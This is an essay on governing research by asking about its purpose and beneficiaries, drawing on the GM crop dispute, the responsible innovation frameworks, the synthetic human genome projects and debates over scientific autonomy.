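# Asking why research is done and whom it serves, as a way of governing it

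## Background: product, process and purpose questions

Governments control new technology mainly by judging its products. A company that wants to sell a drug, a pesticide or a new kind of seed must first convince a regulator that the product is acceptably safe. Purpose questions are about the research itself, often years before there is anything to sell: why do people want to do this work, who will benefit, what will they gain, and what could they do instead? Since about 2010, several European research funders have tried to ask the scientists they fund such questions, as part of an approach called responsible innovation. Its advocates based part of their case on the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s, which official answers about safety failed to settle because the dispute was only partly about safety.

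### Why regulators ask about safety

An old bargain between science and the state underlies the attention to products. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) describes it as the social contract for science. Scientists are free to choose their work and in return promise society useful results. This arrangement gives people outside science little reason to ask why a project exists. Ethics committees look at how researchers treat people, animals and genetic material during the work, and regulators look at the risks of the resulting products.

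Safety also suits regulators because they can apply the same test to every applicant. By 1990 European governments had written rules for genetically modified organisms that required approval before any field trial or sale. They wanted the rules to match across borders so that the products could move freely in a single market (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, 2001). Many people in industry and at the European Commission also hoped that cautious rules would keep the public calm. A test of need would have been much harder to harmonise, because officials would have had to say which crops Europe ought to want.

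But risk assessment has limits too. In the strict sense, a risk exists only where assessors can say both what might happen and how likely it is, and with a new technology they often can say neither. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing by researchers funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, uses "uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes are clear but their odds are not, and "ignorance" for cases where assessors do not even know what to look for. It gives CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, as an example of such a surprise.

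### The dispute over genetically modified crops

In April 1996 the Commission authorised imports of a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive a weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived that November, mixed with ordinary soya, and ingredients made from them went unlabelled into many everyday foods. Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe. In December the Commission approved a pest-resistant maize, although only France had been willing to vote for it at a ministers' meeting in June. Austria, Luxembourg and (briefly) Italy then banned the maize. In June 1999 five governments said they would hold up any new approvals, and by mid-July three large British supermarket chains had cleared modified ingredients from their shelves.

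British ministers responded to public unease about GM foods by saying they would follow "sound science", and often put the unease down to ignorance or hysteria. Their advisory committees examined one product at a time. According to the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, no committee had considered whether the country needed GM foods, what social benefits to expect from them, or how the effects of many such crops might add up for wildlife, health or farming. People wanted to know who stood to gain or lose, but nobody in the regulatory system had the job of telling them.

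Researchers had anticipated the public row over genetically modified crops in Britain. In *Uncertain world* (1997), Grove-White and colleagues at Lancaster University reported on focus groups they had held in 1996, before the row began. The participants knew little genetics but had plenty to say about how regulators and companies behave, and about where the crops would take farming and the food trade. The government's chief scientist, Robert May, wrote in March 1999 that he wished he had read the study earlier.

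Marris and colleagues then ran 55 focus group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 1998 and 1999. Participants asked whether anyone had seriously assessed the risks, why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, and who had decided to develop them. The questions hardly varied between countries, although the controversy was fierce in France and barely visible in Spain.

The researchers thought purpose came up so persistently because of what people believed about uncertainty. Participants took it for granted that nobody could foresee the long-term effects of releasing new organisms, and they did not ask for zero risk. But if surprises are bound to come, it makes sense to ask whether the reason for going ahead justifies accepting them. So people weighed uncertainty against need more than risks against benefits. One participant said that if tomatoes were about to die out,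 it would be worth trying to modify them. Participants viewed medical uses of the same techniques more favourably, partly because a drug treats an illness, often with no alternative, whereas European shops were already full of food.

This is an interpretation, and the evidence for it has limits. Focus groups are not a representative sample, the teams in all five countries used one shared protocol, and Lancaster researchers had a large part in both studies. People also still worried about safety. A few years later, just after a national debate on GM crops in Britain, MORI's *GM Food* survey found that 36% of people were against GM food, 13% were in favour, and 39% were neither for nor against. It also found that 85% thought too little was known about GM food's long-term effects on health, but 56% agreed that GM crops could help people in developing countries. Many people evidently had both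 sorts of worry, while the regulatory system dealt with only one.

The market can only partly settle questions of need. Shoppers could choose whether to buy a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and it was selling well in two British supermarkets in 1996. They had no such choice with GM soya, because they could not tell which foods contained it. Shoppers also choose only after companies and public funders have decided which crops to develop.

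Even a safety review depends on earlier choices about what to assess. In work reported by the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer asked twelve leading figures from all sides of the GM dispute to list the criteria by which they would judge GM crops and the alternatives. They listed 117 criteria, from wildlife to the cost to consumers, then scored the options and weighted the criteria. The results depended mostly on which criteria each person had picked, and much less on the scores or weights. Official assessment of GM crops in Britain did not cover any participant's full list. The exercise suggests that regulators decide a good part of the answer when they choose what to measure, though twelve people cannot represent a country.

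### The dilemma of control and responsible innovation

Waiting for a product before asking questions brings another difficulty, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 as the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when people do not yet know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. For example, engineers could easily have redesigned the car in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

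Purpose questions avoid part of this problem because the reasons for a project exist from the day someone proposes it, so a funder can examine them while it is still easy to change course. However, promised benefits are as hard to forecast as harms, and a good reason does not guarantee a good result. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can correct when they turn out badly, and to keep several options open. The advice about options bears directly on purpose, since people must ask what the alternatives are before they can keep them open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's thinking.

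Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research that tries to shape its direction early, with the public involved, as well as controlling its risks later. Owen and colleagues put the change simply: society should ask what it wants science to do, and not only what it wants science to avoid. The version that the rest of this account relies on is that of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, who developed it partly through work with SPICE, a British research project on deliberately cooling the climate. It has four dimensions:

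- Anticipation means thinking through what a project might lead to, intended or not, by asking "what if" instead of trying to predict.
- Reflexivity means examining the purposes, motives and assumptions behind the work, including one's own.
- Inclusion means bringing members of the public and other outsiders into the discussion.
- Responsiveness means being able and willing to change the direction of the research in the light of what the discussion turns up.

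The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, words them as anticipate, reflect, engage and act, which gives the AREA framework its name.

Responsiveness is the most demanding of these. Owen and colleagues observe that governments had held citizens' juries and consensus conferences on new technology for decades, but too often policy continued unchanged. They also warn that the new term may become a label for business as usual. At a workshop in Brussels in May 2011, Octavi Quintana, a research director at the Commission, said that involving civil society early was necessary "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". That could describe a way of easing the introduction of technologies whose goals are already fixed.

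Owen and colleagues also discuss a proposal by René von Schomberg, a Commission official, on where the goals should come from. He held that Europe had already agreed on the right ones in its treaties, including economic growth, jobs, environmental quality and sustainable development. But these aims can conflict, and Owen and colleagues regard the choice of which comes first as political.

### The three kinds of question

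Stilgoe and colleagues drew on a review of 17 public dialogues to sort the questions people ask about new science into three kinds. Their table follows.

| Kind | Questions |
|---|---|
| Product | How will the risks and benefits be distributed? What other impacts can we anticipate? How might these change in the future? What don't we know about? What might we never know about? |
| Process | How should standards be drawn up and applied? How should risks and benefits be defined and measured? Who is in control? Who is taking part? Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? How do we know we are right? |
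| Purpose | Why are researchers doing it? Are these motivations transparent and in the public interest? Who will benefit? What are they going to gain? What are the alternatives? |

Weedkiller-resistant soya shows how these questions differ. Participants in Marris and colleagues' focus groups asked whether eating the bean meant eating the weedkiller too, and whether farmers would spray more of it. Toxicologists and field trials can largely answer these product questions. The product row also includes benefits and things that nobody yet knows, which are outside the British committees' remit.

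Process questions about the same bean would remain even if it were harmless. Who decided that it should enter the food supply, and why did nobody tell shoppers? Could regulators stand up to a large company? If harm appeared in twenty years, who would be held responsible? A government can deal with some of these questions without changing the crop, for instance by requiring labels or monitoring the crop after its release.

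Questions about purpose include why anyone developed a bean that survives weedkiller, what the seed company and the farmer stood to gain, and what else breeders could have worked on with the same money. A safety test cannot answer these questions, nor does a worthy purpose settle those about product and process. Participants thought it was good to feed poor countries, but they doubted that GM crops would do it, and they noticed that the first GM crops on sale were for farmers in rich countries.

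Benefits appear in both the product and purpose rows, which can cause confusion. The product question calls for a forecast of where the gains and losses will fall, while the purpose question is about whom the work is meant to benefit. Participants believed that producers were getting most of the benefit from GM foods while consumers and the environment carried the risk. It is a separate question whether anyone had intended that outcome or had merely failed to think about it.

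Researchers can reflect on their work at two levels, and the questions in the table are not all at the same level. First-order reflexivity means reflecting on how to do the work better while taking its goals and values as given. For example, a plant breeder who learns that pollen travels further than expected might plant a wider buffer strip around a trial field. Second-order reflexivity means reflecting on the goals, values and background assumptions themselves. The same breeder might ask whether resistance to weedkiller was worth pursuing when drought was the bigger problem for poor farmers, or why the laboratory had assumed that people who objected must be ignorant of genetics.

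First-order answers, such as the wider strip, are often enough for product questions. Purpose questions call for second-order reflection, but people can answer them without it. For example, a breeder who is asked why the work matters can reply, without reconsidering anything, that it will help to feed the world.

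## Wording the questions and judging the answers

A scientist who is asked "Why are you doing this?" can easily deflect the question by truthfully citing a personal ambition, a technical target or a hope for patients. Anyone who wants more than that has to decide whose reasons they are asking for, and how they will tell a good answer from one that only sounds pleasant.

### Whose purpose

A purpose is the end that a project should serve, and a motivation is what moves a particular person or organisation to pursue it. One project usually has several of each. The researcher may be curious about how cells work. The project plan states an objective, the funder may have a much wider aim, and anyone who invests in a company built on the results wants a return.

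All four are visible around the Synthetic Human Genome project (SynHG), a British effort to develop ways of building human DNA from scratch. In BBC News's *Controversial project to create artificial human DNA begins* (2025), Julian Sale, one of the project's biologists, described hopes for treatments that let people grow old with less disease. The project has a narrower objective. The team will spend five years on basic tools and aims to build one complete human chromosome within five to ten years, according to Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes* (2025). Wellcome, a medical charity, is paying £10 million because it wants discoveries about health and disease. Investors are connected to the project indirectly. Jason Chin, who leads SynHG, also founded Constructive Bio, a company that builds synthetic genomes, and private investors have put $58 million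 into the company, as Endpoints News reported in *Constructive Bio raises $58M for synbio work, and Nobel laureate joins board*.

These purposes can coexist for years and then conflict. Suppose synthetic chromosomes turned out to be excellent for studying genes but useless for treating anyone. A curious biologist would carry on, an investor would want to stop, and a health charity would have to decide how much it valued the knowledge. Ownership is another likely source of conflict. Wellcome has asked social scientists to study how researchers can share the new knowledge fairly, whereas the investment firm Amadeus Capital, in *Constructive Bio*, advertises that company's exclusive access to science from Chin's former laboratory. That access may not extend to anything SynHG produces, but asking only the biologists about purpose would not reveal whether it does.

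### A grid of questions for computing research

Jirotka and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, worked on the wording of such questions for computing. Between 2011 and 2013 their team interviewed British computer scientists, from doctoral students to leading figures, along with funding managers and representatives of professional bodies. Interviewees said that nobody can predict what users and companies will do with software, and that it can spread around the world on the day it is released. So many people work on a system that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Computing systems also increasingly merge with one another, and if it is unclear where a system ends, it is also unclear what it is for.

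The researchers sorted these concerns under four headings: process, product, purpose and people. The 2013 table of questions had no separate heading for people. They crossed the four headings with the four dimensions of the AREA framework to make a grid of sixteen cells. ORBIT, the online resource that grew out of the project, sets out the full grid in its *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* (2018). The grid's purpose column reads as follows.

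| Dimension | Purpose questions | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Why should this research be undertaken? | Grand challenges, economic growth, social need, scientific curiosity |
| Reflect | Is the research controversial? How could you do it differently? | Ethical, social and political controversy; alternatives |
| Engage | Is the research agenda acceptable? | Ways of involving the public |
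| Act | How do we ensure that the implied future is desirable? | Considering that future at the outset; reflection on purpose as part of funding and evaluation |

The "implied future" is the world in which the results would be useful. For example, a team that designs sensors to monitor old people at home is probably assuming that carers will visit less often, and may never have discussed whether anyone wants that.

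Stilgoe and colleagues counted "who will benefit?" as a purpose question, but the grid puts it in the people column, next to questions about who sets research priorities and whom the research is for. A team that reads only the purpose column will miss all three questions.

The accompanying guidance is also rather soft. On the question of why the work should happen, ORBIT's *Area 4P Framework* tells researchers to justify it to a broad audience in plain language and define how it might maximise social and economic impact. This comes close to inviting a sales pitch. Jirotka and colleagues intended the questions to open up discussion, not as an examination, and they admit that the framework cannot remove conflicts between opposed interests. That is reasonable for a workshop, but a funder still has to judge the answer.

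### Five tests of an answer

The five tests below are a synthesis. Two are based directly on Stilgoe and colleagues' questions about purpose, one extends a worry about money in an essay on human genome synthesis, and two are added here.

- Could the answer turn out to be wrong? This addition borrows the standard that scientists apply to a hypothesis. It should not become a demand for a list of uses, which Jirotka and colleagues' interviewees doubted that anyone could foresee. In basic research it is enough to name the question that the work would settle.
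- Who exactly benefits, and what do they gain? Stilgoe and colleagues ask both. "Society" is too wide a reply, because nobody can later check whether society received anything.
- What is the alternative? This is also one of their questions, and ORBIT repeats it as "How could you do it differently?" The useful comparison is with the best other use of the same money, since almost any project looks good beside doing nothing.
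- Does the answer fit the money and the patents? Endy and Zoloth (2016), in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?*, were troubled that most of the people first discussing the project stood to gain materially from it. A financial interest does not make a stated purpose false. But if a team promises tools for everyone and then licenses them to one company, it has something to explain.
- What would make the work pointless? This is the other addition, and it differs from the first test because a team can hit its target exactly and still find that something cheaper has made the result unnecessary.

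### The case of the synthetic human genome

A human genome is about three billion chemical letters of DNA. Biologists can already edit parts of it, but synthesising it would mean building all of it from simple chemicals and putting it into a cell. On 10 May 2016 about 150 invited scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met at Harvard to discuss doing this within ten years. The same day Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University, published their essay on whether anyone should do it. Three weeks later the organisers set out their plan in *The Genome Project–Write* (Boeke and colleagues, 2016). In 2025 a British team began SynHG, which has a smaller first target.

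#### Why do it?

The 2016 organisers gave a testable answer: they aimed to cut the cost of engineering and testing large genomes more than a thousandfold within ten years. But this price target doesn't explain why anyone should want cheaper genomes. According to Endy and Zoloth, the cost of assembling DNA had fallen from four dollars a letter to three cents since 2003, which brought the fragments for a human genome down from $12 billion to $90 million. Further falls on that scale might need enormous demand, and on this account the human genome's main role was to supply it.

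The organisers' next move fits that reading. By May 2018 they still had no dedicated funding, and they switched their main effort to making a human cell line that viruses cannot infect. Scientific American's *Scientists Downsize Bold Plan to Make Human Genome from Scratch* (2018) reported that improving DNA technology was still the main goal. One leader, Nancy Kelley, expected the new target to make fundraising easier. Virus-proof cells would be useful, because companies grow vaccines and protein drugs in cells that viruses can contaminate, but the organisers appear to have chosen this use partly to suit the technology.

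SynHG's backers give several reasons for the project, of uneven quality. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, who is not presented as a member of the team, gives one of the clearer ones in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a Wellcome announcement*. Only a small part of the genome codes for proteins, he says, and nobody knows how much of the rest matters. Testing it piece by piece is slow, expensive and often unrewarding, so it would help to build and redesign whole stretches. An experiment could test that claim. It is much harder to see what evidence would count against Chin's remark, in News Sniffer's copy of *UK scientists to synthesise human genome*, that the information may help to treat "almost any disease". Michael Dunn of Wellcome expects answers to questions that nobody can yet anticipate. That is a fair description of much basic research, but a funder couldn't use it to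 tell this project from another.

Tom Collins, who approved the grant, gave BBC News a different reason. He said Wellcome had considered the consequences of not acting, and that because someone will develop the technology one day, it is better to do it now and responsibly. This argument supports taking care over the work if it is coming anyway, but as a reason to begin, it depends on a forecast with no date, and it could be made for almost any technology that a rival might build. The 2016 plan also counts somewhat against it, since that project had famous leaders and failed to attract enough money.

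#### Who benefits?

Boeke and colleagues listed transplantable organs, safer cell therapies, and cheaper vaccines and drugs as possible benefits. Wellcome's list is similar and adds crops that can withstand extreme climates. Both lists include benefits for patients, but neither identifies a group whose treatment should improve first. Wellcome expects a full synthetic genome to take decades, so the most certain beneficiaries of the first ten years are laboratories that want better tools. Naming those laboratories would be a respectable answer to the question of whom the research serves, and it would be easier to check than a promise of healthier old age.

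Who benefits later also depends on who can pay. Joy Zhang, the sociologist who leads SynHG's social research, writes in *People want to engage with science. Don't mistake questions for controversy* that whether patients can get gene therapy is a political and structural matter as well as a scientific one, and that new techniques may widen health inequalities. Wellcome acknowledges that genomic research has drawn too heavily on people of European ancestry and wants SynHG's studies to include others. That should help the researchers hear about the needs of a wider range of people, but it cannot guarantee anyone treatment.

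#### What else could they do?

Endy and Zoloth propose more concrete alternatives than most critics. They wanted better tools for building DNA and disputed only that synthesising a human genome was the right way to get them. They argued that scientists could instead synthesise less controversial genomes with more immediate uses, or improve machines that print short pieces of DNA on demand. They recalled that after a team built the polio virus from scratch in 2002, DNA synthesis lost public funding, which held back unrelated research. Boeke and colleagues partly concede the argument, saying that many useful innovations may come from pilot projects well short of a whole genome.

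Sudarshan Pinglay, a later advocate who attended the Harvard meeting as a first-year graduate student, conceded more, writing in *Nature* in June 2026 that the virus-proof cell line was arguably of limited scientific value. Pinglay argues in *Why a Synthetic Human Genome is Still Worth Building* that the work would mostly have applied what biologists already knew about the genetic code, and that in many cases they could protect cells well enough by changing a few genes or blocking the virus's way in. Pinglay would instead cut the human genome down to the smallest version on which a cell can live, to test with each deletion whether the cell needed the missing piece. Researchers have already cut one bacterium from 901 genes to 473 this way, and found that some genes that seem dispensable when removed one at a time matter for healthy growth.

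Wellcome compares SynHG with genome editing, and says that synthesis allows larger changes and can show which differences in DNA cause which traits. This explains what the method adds, but a funder would also need to know what £10 million would achieve in editing or sequencing. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, told the Science Media Centre that vital work remains in those fields. Wellcome gave no such comparison in its announcement.

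#### Does the answer fit the money and patents?

The 2016 proposal came with detailed disclosures. George Church, one of its leaders, had financial ties to several companies in the field and was an inventor on Harvard patents and applications for making and testing long DNA. The software company Autodesk sponsored the meetings. The proposal raised the possibility of pooling patents so that others could use them, but did not commit anyone to doing so. In 2018 Church counted more than $500 million of "related funding". Most of it was investment in loosely connected biotechnology companies, one of which, Ginkgo Bioworks, said it had no involvement in the project. Church replied that such companies were relevant whether or not they had formal ties.

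Endy also had an interest, which the essay discloses, as a co-founder of the DNA construction company Gen9. Church had financial ties to Gen9 too, so a leading advocate and a leading critic were connected to the same firm. The alternatives in the essay would also have created demand for synthetic DNA. A list of interests is evidently not enough to predict which side someone will take, but it helps the public ask better questions about what they hear.

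It is not yet clear who will control SynHG's tools. Constructive Bio's *CONEXER* describes an earlier method from Chin's laboratory for assembling long synthetic DNA. The company holds an exclusive licence to that method. Wellcome did not say in its announcement whether SynHG's methods would be open to all. Pat Thomas, who directs the campaign group Beyond GM, asked BBC News who would own synthetic body parts and the data from them.

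#### What would make it pointless?

Neither project published an answer to this. Pinglay's criticism suggests what an answer might have been in 2018: "We will stop if a few targeted changes protect cells well enough." A comparable answer for SynHG might be to stop if editing can make thousands of changes at once, or if computer models predict the effects of DNA changes so well that building the DNA adds little.

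Technical milestones are a poor substitute for answers about a project's purpose. In December 2025, Chin and Sale's groups reported that they had moved human chromosomes into mouse cells and back into human cells without damage. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology explains in *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project* that researchers will use the mouse cell to rewrite a chromosome, which they have not yet done. The result makes the project look more feasible but has little bearing on whether it is worth finishing.

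#### Is the agenda acceptable, and who decided?

Endy and Zoloth's main complaint was that people were planning how to do the work before openly discussing whether it was right. They wanted theologians, philosophers and critics of synthetic biology to take part in that discussion. On the radio programme *Science Friday*, a defender of the closed meeting said that scientists need room to think aloud, and even say silly things, before they present a plan to the public. Zoloth answered that Autodesk had announced the plan weeks before the meeting, which suggests that the discussion there was already about how to proceed.

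SynHG started its social research alongside the laboratory work. Zhang's programme, Care-full Synthesis, will run studies in Europe, Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas on what different societies want from genome synthesis, how to share the knowledge, and what policies each region would need "if and when desired". Zhang says the findings will help decide where to set red lines, and that public questioning is also how a society decides whether to adopt a technology. Zhang objects to the word "controversial" because it can put people off before they have asked any questions. ORBIT's wording deserves the same criticism. A team could more usefully ask what people disagree about and why.

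Care-full Synthesis can ask all this more thoroughly than a one-day meeting could, but Wellcome had already decided to fund the laboratory work, so participants can hope to influence the uses and limits of genome synthesis more than the decision to begin. Wellcome's announcement doesn't mention any power for the programme to redirect or halt the science. Pinglay proposes that a future project have a committee of scientists, ethicists and members of the public that could stop its funding.

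## Whether to ask: scientific autonomy and its critics

A funder that gives a committee the power to stop a project, as Pinglay suggests, has already decided that it should consider what research is for. Many scientists disagree. They think researchers should choose their own problems, and that society gets more from science when nobody outside asks about the purpose of their work.

### The case for autonomy

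Vannevar Bush (1945) made the best-known official case for this freedom in *Science—the Endless Frontier*. Bush, an engineer, had run American war research, and President Roosevelt had asked him how to apply its lessons in peacetime. He answered that science advances on a broad front when free people follow their curiosity into subjects of their own choice. Many of the scientists who led the development of radar, for example, had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. Bush thought treatments for heart disease or cancer might likewise come from research on something else. He wanted a federal agency with steady funds that would leave universities in control of their own staff, methods and choice of research. In 1950 Congress founded the National Science Foundation, which differed somewhat from the agency he had proposed.

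Bush justified public spending on research by the health, jobs and security it would bring. He wanted active government support for fields that private funders neglected, such as housing and public health, and he credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time. Under his scheme, the public paid for research and set its broad aims, while scientists chose which problems to work on.

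In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who had turned to philosophy, compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group must finish quickly. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no more than that person could do alone. The group does best when they all work in sight of one another and each responds to the pieces the others place. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results and adjusting their work in response, much as buyers and sellers respond to prices in a market.

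This still leaves the problem of dividing money between fields, since no scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi answered that each scientist can also judge neighbouring fields, and that these overlapping judgments connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Together, he argued, scientists can identify which subjects are growing and which are exhausted, while a ministry has no comparable source of knowledge.

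In 1945 the body that advised on grants to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The chemists recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody raised this with Polanyi, then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. He preferred his university's habit of hiring the most distinguished physicist it could attract, whatever the speciality, which had brought it Ernest Rutherford and others.

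Polanyi compared the state's proper role to that of a king who appoints and pays judges but does not tell them how to decide cases. The philosopher Márta Fehér points out that this means the state must pay for science and expect no return, even when its own interests suffer. Polanyi believed voters would accept this, because the public enjoys discoveries about the universe for their own sake.

Polanyi's jigsaw comparison describes how scientists solve problems better than how anyone should choose them. A jigsaw has one correct picture, and someone chose the puzzle before the helpers sat down. The Royal Society's exercise was also a poor test of public direction, since scientists drew up the lists and had no money to back them. Polanyi's measure of scientific value included how interesting a subject is, and he thought living things much more interesting than inanimate ones, which is partly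 a judgment about what matters to people. He also set aside industrial and government laboratories, so his argument leaves out most research now done in rich countries.

### Can anyone foresee the uses?

In January 1945, someone on a BBC discussion programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had provided one. Einstein could hardly have considered the bomb when he began work on the theory half a century earlier, and Polanyi concluded from this that "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

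The story is less convincing than it looks, because thousands of people in America were already secretly building the bomb when Polanyi and Russell failed to think of a use. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and soon after the discovery of fission in late 1938 many physicists realised that a weapon might be possible. Asking Einstein about uses in 1905 would have been pointless, but by 1939 a nuclear physicist could have answered the question.

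In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, must avoid recklessness and negligence. She holds them responsible for what a reasonable colleague could foresee, but not for every use that someone later finds. Scientists could leave outside overseers to consider the consequences of research, but they would then have to let those overseers interfere. Scientists who want to keep their autonomy therefore have a reason to consider the consequences themselves.

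Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, doubted that useful discoveries usually come as a surprise, and thought the laser was an exception. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, first published in 1963, Weinberg (1964) expected science to demand more than society could afford, so someone would have to choose between fields. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* summarises the tests he proposed. Internal criteria concern how well scientists can do the work, including whether the field is ready for progress and its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone should pay for the work, based on its value to technology, other sciences and society. Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight.

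Weinberg then graded five fields. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a set of online notes on his essays, quotes these passages at length. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and correctly expected it to help with cancer, birth defects and viral diseases. He also thought that reactors able to draw on the earth's leftover uranium and thorium for millions of years could be ready within ten or fifteen years, with a tenth of the effort then going into human spaceflight. Such reactors are still rare. This was his worst forecast, though he knew the subject extremely well because Oak Ridge was a centre of reactor research.

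### Weizenbaum and speech recognition

Speech recognition offers a longer test, because one critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, published his expectations decades before the technology worked well. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he discussed several American projects, funded by the Defense Department's research agency, to make computers understand speech. He asked what the work was for, whom it would serve, and why a talented programmer should help with it.

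Weizenbaum knew of no pressing human problem that machines that recognise speech would make easier to solve. He expected them to cost so much that only governments and perhaps a few huge companies could buy them. The Navy hoped to control ships by voice, which he saw as a step towards an automated battlefield. He also thought governments would use the machines to monitor telephone calls, since wiretapping was limited by the labour of listening.

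He was right about the telephones. *The Computers Are Listening* (2015), an Intercept article based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, described how America's National Security Agency turned recorded calls into rough text that analysts could search. Some American prisons use similar software on inmates' calls. His military forecast has proved less accurate. Eurofighter Typhoon pilots, for instance, can give the aircraft spoken commands but cannot use them to release weapons.

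He was wrong about the cost and the benefits. Ordinary phones now recognise speech, and in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a capable system that anyone can download for free. Deaf people read live captions, people who cannot use a keyboard dictate letters, and doctors dictate notes.

Weizenbaum's question was a good way to find a danger early, but it would have been a poor basis for a ban. He could foresee the surveillance because the machine was meant to turn speech into text, which saves someone from having to listen. The everyday benefits depended on cheap chips and mobile phones, which were much harder to predict in 1976. If the sponsors had stopped because of his doubts, they might have delayed both some surveillance and the captions.

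One case can't show how often such warnings come true. People remember Weizenbaum partly because a striking warning of his did, and they forget the critics who were wrong. His task was also easier than predicting the uses of relativity, because he was judging an engineering project whose sponsor had already named some uses.

### Do good reasons lead to good results?

Knowing the true purpose of research may not help much in predicting what it will lead to. One of the first drugs for cancer chemotherapy was nitrogen mustard, which doctors at Yale began to study during the Second World War under a contract for research on chemical weapons. Good intentions can also lead to harm. In 1945 Bush listed the insecticide DDT among the advances that had all but conquered diseases such as typhus, but it built up in food chains and thinned the eggshells of birds of prey.

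This would be a serious objection if funders asked about purpose only to predict results, but knowing the purpose also lets them look for a better way to achieve it. Weinberg did this with human spaceflight. He wrote that if America wanted prestige, it should ask whether putting a man on the moon would bring more of it than stopping the waterlogging of farmland in Pakistan's Indus Valley. If the real reason was military, he thought the government should say so. He could make both points without knowing the engineers' private motives.

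Weinberg extended the idea in a second essay in 1964, arguing that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same goal. His example was a budget of $200 million a year to slow the growth of India's population. Officials could spend it on studying fertility or on buying existing contraceptive devices, perhaps paying women to accept them. Today the example reads as a warning about his method, because he compared the means carefully but took the goal for granted, without asking whether Indian women shared it. This kind of first-order reflection can help people pursue a bad purpose more efficiently.

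### Who has the right to judge?

People disagree about what research should achieve, so a funder that asks about purpose must let somebody judge the answers. Polanyi had reason to worry about who would judge. The Soviet government had suppressed genetics for about 25 years, and he feared milder interference in Britain. He also thought the general public could not help judge research, because discoveries come only to people immersed in a problem.

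But scientists also disagree about purposes, even when they accept the same criteria. In *Two Open Letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), Victor Weisskopf, head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted Weinberg's external criteria but rejected the low mark Weinberg had given high-energy physics. Weisskopf said that a science of what all matter consists of could not be remote from other sciences. Weinberg replied that few scientists in other fields were waiting for results from high-energy physics, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom had been holding up all of physical science. Both men were eminent physicists, and each was more generous to his own laboratory's subject.

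In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what an ideal group of representatives would choose after proper discussion. The representatives would start with their own wishes, then learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve and how likely it is to succeed, and from one another what each needs and why. They would then revise their wishes and agree on priorities and on moral limits to the methods. This standard does not rely on scientists alone or on simple votes, which Kitcher thinks would give too much power to ignorance and short-term interests.

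Nobody has held this discussion, and real people might still disagree at the end. Whoever explained the options could also steer the result. The standard is more useful for finding what an existing agenda leaves out. Kitcher and James Flory, for example, later argued that medical research neglects diseases that mostly affect the poor, and it is hard to imagine a representative group choosing this.

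British scientists argued about this after a research council consulted the public on nanomedicine before choosing topics to fund. Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*, a blog post with readers' comments, records that the physicist Philip Moriarty and Rob Doubleday, who had worked on the consultation, held an email debate for the magazine *Science and Public Affairs* titled "Should the direction of research be democratised?" In this case, citizens advised on priorities but had no veto. When a headline said that the public had halted research funding, the blogger replied that the council had also consulted researchers, doctors and companies, and that the size of the budget had not changed.

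Moriarty also argues, in *Reclaiming academia from post-academia* (2008), that commercial pressure damages the values of university science. This complicates the case for keeping the public out, because doing so does not give scientists the freedom Polanyi described if companies and ministries still decide what to fund.

### Should the right ends be fixed in advance?

Advocates of responsible innovation disagree about how much to decide before the discussion starts. Stilgoe and colleagues do not list approved goals. They define responsible innovation as taking care of the future by looking after science together in the present, which is compatible with many futures. This fits their framework, because public discussion cannot change the direction of research if its organisers have already settled the conclusion. Goals on a fixed list would also be exempt from second-order questions.

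The drawback is that the framework gives a funder little reason to reject any particular goal. A careful, inclusive discussion might still end in support for a harmful project, or for one that suits the people who had time to attend.

Von Schomberg (2013), writing mainly from a European policy perspective in *A vision of responsible innovation*, accepts less openness in return for firmer standards. Under his definition, which Fondazione Bassetti reproduces, innovators and the rest of society should respond to one another so that both the process and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He takes his goals from the European Union treaties, which elected governments signed, so a funder that rejects a project on the basis of those goals can cite a public mandate instead of its staff's preferences.

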